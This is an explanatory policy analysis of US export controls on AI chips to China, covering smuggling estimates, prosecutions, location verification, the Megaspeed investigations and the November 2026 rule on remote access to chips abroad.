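
Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total, according to the figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. The January rule excludes military users, but it uses the export regulations' definitions rather than the Pentagon's list, so the approvals may have been lawful even though they look inconsistent with the rule's purpose.

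Few of the chips shipped at first. Hindustan Times lists orders that the published records mark as "not shipped". Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal". Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the three months to October 25. On November 17 it said that it had stopped shipping them. Kress gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

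Meanwhile, China's own government had held back most of the imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Beijing was encouraging its companies to buy domestic processors. The American cap has never been seriously tested, because Chinese officials were letting in far fewer chips than American officials had approved.

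The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sales, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. BIS may be able to settle the question from Nvidia's delivery records, but the published licences show only what BIS approved.

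## Resale and smuggling of restricted chips

A restricted chip can be sold several times before it reaches a data centre, and each sale is a chance to divert it, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

Controls are harder to enforce when more firms hold chips, because a barred buyer needs only one willing seller. Suppose each firm independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to break the rules at the price on offer. The chance that at least one is willing is then about 3 per cent among three chip makers and 95 per cent among 300 resellers. Steel scrap, which was sold through many dealers, was harder to control than mill steel for much the same reason.

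In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had built a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had shipped the rack legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, with the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte could trace the serial numbers to that customer afterwards, but it had not known where the rack went next.

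Some diverted chips are first sold inside the United States. The Wire China describes a plea agreement in which Alan Hsu, who ran the company Hao Global, admitted agreeing to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so export officials had no application to examine.

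Blacklists have a similar weakness, because a listed company can act through companies that are not listed. The United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* reports that an American subsidiary with a new name exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Much of this went to data centres that serve Chinese customers from abroad. Other equipment from Inspur's network went to a Malaysian manufacturer that has been shipping expensive servers to China.

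### The smuggler's calculation

A middleman who holds a chip can sell it legally or divert it. Let G be the price gap, h the added cost of handling a diverted chip, q the probability of being caught, and F the penalty per chip. For a middleman who cares only about average profit, diversion pays when

G > h + qF

To make diversion unprofitable, the government therefore needs q to be at least (G − h)/F.

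A purchase order described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) provides a realistic legal price. It covered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices in China at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. The table also includes a handling cost of $2,500 a chip and two possible penalties. These three figures are invented for illustration.

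| Barred buyer pays | Price gap | Chance of being caught needed if the penalty is $50,000 a chip | Chance needed if the penalty is $100,000 a chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $43,750 | $8,750 | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| $52,500 | $17,500 | 30% | 15% |
| $70,000 | $35,000 | 65% | 32.5% |

When the gap doubles from $17,500 to $35,000, the government has to catch slightly more than twice as many diversions, because the handling cost stays the same. It can also double the penalty.

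Stricter export controls can raise the price of smuggled chips, which makes smuggling more profitable and the controls harder to enforce. When Chinese buyers lost legal access to the H20 in April 2025, they had more reason to pay for smuggled chips, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of AI chips between April and July. Easier licensing of H200s in 2026 should have lowered the price of smuggled H200s, at least where Chinese officials allowed legal imports, but it did much less for buyers who wanted Blackwells.

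Prison deters large schemes less, per chip, than small ones. Suppose a smuggler would pay $5 million to avoid a prison sentence. That is $50,000 a chip for someone who diverts 100 chips, but only $500 a chip for someone who diverts 10,000. Judges can give longer sentences for larger schemes, but nobody can serve a hundred times as long. Fines, however, can grow with the value of the goods. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that several known cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. One was a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, so a $200 million fine would come to about $83,000 a chip. With a legal price of $35,000 and the same handling cost, that fine would deter the seller if the chance of paying it were about 15 per cent. But it would be hard to collect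 from people who may live outside the United States.

Seizing chips in transit is harder than prosecuting smugglers later, but it deters them more because they also lose the sale. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier shipments, but by then those chips are already in use in China.

### Estimates of how many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval), with a median of 660,000. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It combines two calculations, one based on chips that left legal supply chains and one based on the market for those chips inside China. Both draw each uncertain number at random many thousands of times and record the spread of results.

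The first calculation starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of that total. Servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro account for about 141,000, and chips that the cloud company Megaspeed imported but reporters could not locate account for about 111,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

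Epoch AI discounts these allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling. A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all of the smaller cases, then subtracts a fifth for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 150,000 chips. Epoch AI's median guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, which would make the true total about 600,000. The full calculation gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

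Nobody has measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, roughly 25 and 33 per cent, and used a range of 10 to 80 per cent. A count of 150,000 detected chips would imply a total of about 190,000 smuggled chips if 80 per cent were detected, and 1.5 million if 10 per cent were.

For the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. American newspapers had found between 70 and 100 sellers in mid-2024, many with only dozens of chips, although one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range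 of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because a few very large vendors could greatly increase the total.

The two calculations agree fairly well, but the same chips probably appear in both. Supermicro servers, for example, appear in both the indictment and reporting on the Chinese market. The agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the calculations were independent.

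The best-known earlier estimate of chip smuggling, from CNAS, covers only 2024. CNAS extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

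Epoch AI compiled figures that make the estimates easier to compare. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| 2024 and 2025, chips | | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| 2024 and 2025, H100-equivalents | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

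Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 covers two years and measures computing power, while CNAS's estimate of 140,000 covers one year and counts chips. Their chip counts for 2024 are close. Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI assumed that 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 came from Nvidia's H100 generation, while CNAS assumed about 67 per cent and more of the older, weaker A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed many more Blackwells than ChinaTalk did, because the Supermicro indictment and press reports had by then described large numbers of them.

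ChinaTalk's estimate builds on CNAS's, and Epoch AI also adapted its model of Chinese vendors from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the error probably affects all three estimates.

### Malaysian and Chinese trade records

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on indictments or guesses about vendors. When Malaysia exports a server to China, the two countries' customs agencies should record about the same value for it. Epoch AI compared the two sets of records in September 2026 and summarises the results on its page *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

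Importing or selling the chips breaks no Chinese law on export controls, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide a server than the person who sends it. Smuggling would therefore make China's recorded imports exceed the matching exports recorded by other countries. Epoch AI describes the pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That caution is appropriate because trade records from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons. Goods that only pass through a port may count as imports at their destination without counting as exports from the port, and customs offices can classify or value the same machine differently.

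The missing $3.2 billion is consistent with the larger estimates. At the prices in the Supermicro case, it would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or about 90,000 if Chinese customs recorded resale prices twice as high. This trade figure covers only the route through Malaysia, and it cannot simply be added to Epoch AI's total because some of the servers may also appear in the indictments.

Records that name specific chips give a far smaller figure. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and says its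 findings almost certainly understate the trade. The records prove that restricted chips reach China and some of the institutions that want them, but they are weak evidence of the total.

### A third of China's compute, 3 per cent of the world's

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of all AI compute in China at the end of 2025, with a range from about a fifth to more than half. The same median is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

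Nvidia gives an even smaller figure. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that recent court cases involved less than half of one per cent of controlled products and that smuggling is a "nonfactor". This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. The Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips, which would be 0.4 per cent of 20 million. Nvidia's figure excludes smuggling that never reached a court and is a share of worldwide supply.

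The American rules are meant to limit how much compute China has, so smuggling is better compared with China's total, although a leak of 3 per cent would be small for an allocation control. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling gave China about half as much compute as legal imports and its own factories combined, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

A Chinese laboratory would still have found it harder to use those chips than xAI did, because they are spread over many owners and some arrived in batches of a few hundred. A batch that small can run a finished model for customers but cannot train a leading one. Nvidia also refuses to repair or support restricted products, according to its spokesman in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Without repairs and support, a chip is worth less to a barred buyer,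 which narrows the price gap a little.

CNAS estimated a smaller share for 2024, with smuggled chips providing 10 per cent (range 1 to 40 per cent) of the computing power China acquired for training and a somewhat lower share of its computing power for running models. The H20 was still legal to export to China then, and Blackwell chips had barely begun to arrive, so China's dependence on smuggling probably rose in 2025.

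Licence applications give a rough indication of how many chips China would have bought without the ban, which neither share measures. The applications covered 3.4 million chips in the six months to May 2026, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that only 280,000 were smuggled in all of 2025. Even if buyers requested three times as many chips as they wanted, smuggling at the 2025 rate would have met only about an eighth of their real demand. The ban has probably kept far more compute out of China than smugglers have brought in.

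### Prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought several large cases since 2025.

| Case | Amount | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought, with at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | Three people charged in March 2026, one guilty plea in October |
| Greg Lui, Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | Charged in autumn 2026 |
| Order in the names of Thai companies | $170 million ordered | Three people charged in March 2026 |
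| Alan Hsu, Hao Global | At least $160 million exported or intended for export | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the largest case, whose defendants include a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro. They allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers and send most of them on to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

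Officials sometimes stop a smuggling scheme partway, as in Hsu's case. He and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, about a quarter of the 7,000 he had agreed to buy.

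Other cases took much longer to reach a court. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that three people began planning in May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. Prosecutors filed charges almost three years later. The Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, about two and a half years before the indictment. A chip does much of its useful work in that time, and a conviction does not recover the chip.

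Judges can impose up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break the export law, but in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). If sentences like that become normal, the penalty smugglers expect will come almost entirely from fines and the seizure of profits.

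### The export agency's resources

When CNAS wrote in June 2025, BIS had a total budget of $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls, including those on Russia, and this enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on more rules. By comparison, CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from three reported cases.

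The whole trade is much larger than these three cases. If smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025 with a price gap of $17,500 on each, they had about $4.9 billion that year to cover handling and bribes and keep as profit. The $17,500 is only the illustrative figure from the table, but the true total would have to be almost ninety times smaller to match the enforcement budget.

CNAS proposed paying informers, which may be the cheapest way to raise the chance of catching smugglers. A barred buyer will not report a sale, but a reward could persuade a clerk, driver or aggrieved partner to do so, and a scheme involving many firms has many such people. The proposal is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays informers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Tips to that programme have led to between $7 billion and $22 billion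 of penalties since 2011. A programme for chips would probably recover less, because many of the people it exposed would be out of reach of American courts.

CNAS also wanted exporters to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes owner abroad. An investigator who found a chip in Shanghai could then look up its last declared owner instead of asking each seller in turn.

### Laws in the countries where chips change hands

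The United States can forbid the resale of restricted chips in Malaysia, but its officials need Malaysian help to search a warehouse there. Much of a middleman's risk therefore depends on local law.

Under American pressure, Malaysia introduced permits in 2025 for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips. In October 2026 its customs officers intercepted 30 servers worth about $12.2 million at the country's main airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They had seized 72 servers in June. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the seizures show that Malaysian officials can stop at least some shipments. The trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers,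 which suggests that the government does not know who owns the chips in the country.

In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers, which news reports linked to Nvidia chips. A fraud charge punishes a false statement, such as one to a supplier about who will use the servers, so it does not cover a middleman who resells chips without lying to anyone.

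Taiwan prosecutes the export itself. In August 2026, its prosecutors indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, days after Supermicro said it had fired several employees following a smuggling investigation. The scheme allegedly used a Taiwanese trading firm on the list of approved buyers. Approval limited who could buy the chips first, but it did not prevent an approved firm from passing them on. Active prosecution probably matters more in Taiwan than in any other transit country, because Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips and builds many of the servers.

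The November 2026 rule on remote access also tightened American controls on physical shipments. Until then, exporters needed no licence to send most AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore, so BIS could not refuse a doubtful sale in advance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS, citing the risk of diversion, now requires a licence for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but exporters must report these sales. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries.

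The new licence requirements should make diversion through these countries slower and riskier. But an agency with a small budget will have many more applications to read, and middlemen can look for buyers in countries still exempt from licensing.

### Nvidia's checks on its customers

Nvidia says it works with well-known partners and monitors sales of its chips, including resales of older ones. It sometimes inspects large installations. A broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s prompted Nvidia staff to visit, but Epoch AI counts those chips among the ones that reached China.

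Nvidia earns the same price for a chip whether the buyer keeps it or diverts it, and the middleman keeps the premium that a barred buyer pays. Nvidia therefore has little direct financial reason to look hard for diversion, apart from the risks of penalties and stricter rules, which have grown. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to require new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking where chips are running. Partners get preferred access to chips, so cloud companies have some reason to accept the condition during a shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software remains voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses it.

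### What location verification can and cannot do

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET judged the possible methods by their accuracy, their resistance to tampering, and whether officials can verify the results and repeat the check. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning all failed on resistance to tampering, and some also failed other criteria. Only physical inspections and a method based on signal timing passed.

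The timing method works by sending a signal from a trusted server to the chip and measuring how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip's distance d in kilometres must satisfy

d ≤ 150t

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, so a slow reply proves very little. The method therefore needs trusted servers close to where chips are supposed to be.

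CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and rates of smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. Inspections are still useful for following up a suspicious result if the inspectors are thorough. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly tried to convince a Commerce Department inspector that servers already in China were still in a warehouse.

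Location checks raise a smuggler's chance of being caught and the cost of handling, since the smuggler has to spend money to defeat them. Feldgoise expects some deterrence but says nobody can know how much. The timing method has serious limitations, and CSET does not expect any enforcement to stop smuggling completely.

False alarms could offset much of the benefit, because a chip that is broken or switched off cannot respond. Roughly 28 per cent of AI compute is outside the United States, or more than 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1 per cent of the corresponding chips stopped responding for innocent reasons, officials would have to distinguish tens of thousands of them from smuggled ones. They could reduce this work considerably by concentrating on cases where a whole cluster stops responding at once.

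People have disagreed about whether verifying the location of chips is practical. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that software alone could do it fairly cheaply. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* replied in May 2025 that tracking chips in real time was not feasible at scale. Nvidia has since built software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, which weakens that objection. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software relies on security functions in the newest chips, and Nvidia was still exploring how to support older ones. Many of the chips smuggled so far are from those older generations.

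Such features can also reduce buyers' trust. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Permitted customers in other countries may have the same worry, and some might buy chips without them if they can find any.

Tech Policy Press also objected that knowing where a chip is reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore would pass the same location check whether it was serving an American company's customers or training a model for a firm with ties to China.

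## Renting restricted chips in other countries

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced AI chip could often rent time on one in Southeast Asia, where the chip would pass any location check.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to the wording of the October 2023 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not expressly say whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold such an entity only their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but buyers had less reason to smuggle chips when they could apparently rent computing power legally.

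Renting chips is also better for training than smuggling them, because a rented cluster is already networked and housed in a data center, and its operator can get it repaired. However, the tenant loses access if the operator ends the contract.

Whether a control on renting works therefore depends on what the operator knows about its customer. Usage records do not show who owns the customer. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists what the operator has to find out: who benefits from the work, where that company's ultimate parent is headquartered, and whether the customer is an intermediary for someone else.

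### The Megaspeed investigations

A company that rents chips to Chinese customers would place much the same orders as one that secretly forwards chips to China. Investigators in two countries have spent more than a year trying to establish what Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, did with its chips. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the company's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

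The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the American investigation in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges in the statement.

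In February 2025, Singapore began its own investigation into suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere. Police found too little evidence that Huang, a former chief executive, had committed offences over the declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

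On November 23, 2026, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed.

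The most serious allegations come from the press. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing, and that the chips then went to China. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) puts reported purchases for Malaysia in those months at more than $800 million. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The count could resolve much of the dispute over smuggling, because chips still in Megaspeed's data centres cannot have been smuggled, no matter who was renting them.

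Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that blacklisting Megaspeed will do much. BIS left out a designation that would have extended the blacklisting to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers those chips, and that under the listing BIS will presume it should refuse Megaspeed a licence. This response to McGuire seems right for advanced chips.

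### Chinese models trained abroad

There is little public evidence about who rents the chips. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell's November 2026 letter to the commerce secretary cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* describes a New York Times report on A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. Its operator is expected to supply the computing power to a large Chinese technology company.

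These reports make it likely that leading Chinese developers trained models this way, but they do not show how much compute they rented. The rented compute is in addition to the compute that Epoch AI counts inside China.

### The threshold of 12 million

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau, or one of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

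TPP measures a chip's peak speed as the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Including the length makes scores comparable, since a chip typically handles half as many 16-bit numbers as 8-bit ones. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. A total TPP of 12 million is therefore equivalent to just under 758 H100s. National Law Review gives the equivalents for newer chips.

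| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At $35,000 a chip, the 758 H100s needed to reach the threshold cost about $27 million. Megaspeed's reported imports would be about 170 times the threshold. The January 2025 framework would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That allowance applied to shipments, whereas the new threshold limits the computing power a data centre provides to Chinese and other covered companies.

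An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" that pool their resources as one. A customer could still rent 757 H100s from each of many unconnected operators. It would need about 66 operators to reach 50,000 chips, and it could not easily train one large model across the separate clusters. But it could run finished models on them for its own users, so the threshold restricts training models much more than running them.

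### How an export rule reaches a rental

BIS regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, so that its rules reach chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and later gives Chinese companies more than the threshold, the operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Operators that were already doing this when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

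Exporters have to ask operators how they screen their customers, including who owns or controls them. If an operator refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

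BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

A new licence requirement covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers there with an American headquarters or parent are exempt only if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. Holland & Knight also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

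Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. But WilmerHale notes that American operators are not exempt from the restriction on serving Chinese companies. Google, too, would need a licence to give those companies more than 12 million TPP from its Malaysian data centre.

The rule does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company can apparently still rent them. American investigators can at least search those data centres and question their staff without another government's help.

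### Chip designers and foundries

A Chinese company could also design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it. BIS already presumed that an advanced logic chip made for an outside designer was a controlled AI chip, but foundries and packaging firms had several ways to show otherwise. The November rule removes two of them when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, certain other restricted countries, or one of the five newly controlled countries. Such a designer generally needs BIS approval or authorisation, without which the foundry needs a licence to deliver a controlled chip anywhere.

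Foundries and packaging firms must therefore check both where a designer works and where its ultimate parent is based. Firms from some friendly countries are also affected. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

This is probably the easiest part of the rule to enforce, because officials can check most advanced designs through one company, TSMC.

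### Large clouds and small operators

Supervising Google, Microsoft and Amazon is also fairly manageable, because they have lawyers and compliance staff and the US government can fine them at home. The exemption in the five countries pushes new Southeast Asian capacity away from local firms and towards American companies like these, so that capacity should be easier to monitor.

Smaller operators are harder to supervise because there are many of them and they may rent to resellers. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each reseller correctly identifies its customer to the company above it 90 per cent of the time. With one reseller, the operator learns who the final customer is 90 per cent of the time. With a chain of four, that falls to about 66 per cent. Whatever the exact rate, each added reseller makes the identification less reliable unless its checks are perfect.

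Under BIS's presumption of knowledge, an operator that refuses to name its customers may lose its supplier. The presumption is much less effective against false answers, such as convincing papers for a shell company, because a small exporter has little means of checking who really owns a company in a third country. The recommender exemption has a similar problem, since an operator cannot easily tell whether a customer uses a cluster only to rank videos.

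BIS's main threat against a foreign operator is to cut off its supply of future chips. This threat is strong while chips are scarce and the operator wants to expand. It is weaker once the operator's data centre is full, though the operator may still need spare parts. Local governments do not make up for this weakness. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that it lacked full information on where chips end up and that the United States had not supplied everything it asked for. The two governments are working on a way for American officials to enforce their own rules there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their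 chip imports and power use. Those figures would help reveal missing chips but would not identify tenants.

If the rule stops Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, some will offer more for smuggled ones, so BIS may need to spend more on catching smugglers just to keep smuggling from increasing.

### Objections from industry

Lawyers for the industry object first to the work of complying. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden for chip designers, foundries, exporters and cloud providers. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and Morrison Foerster says companies should consider challenging both the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites in their comments to BIS, due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's, which could leave some chips idle. Raising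 the threshold would spare small operators much of this work. A threshold ten times higher, about 7,600 H100s, would still be too low to allow an advanced training run, but it would let operators run far more finished models for Chinese companies without a licence.

BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered chips in a data centre where Chinese companies used more than half of the computing power, and it tells violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. Operators have good reason to feel misled, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which makes it harder to argue that it already had that power. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the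 bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS has a stronger case for new shipments than for the rental of chips that a foreign company already owns, because it has long attached conditions to how buyers use exported goods.

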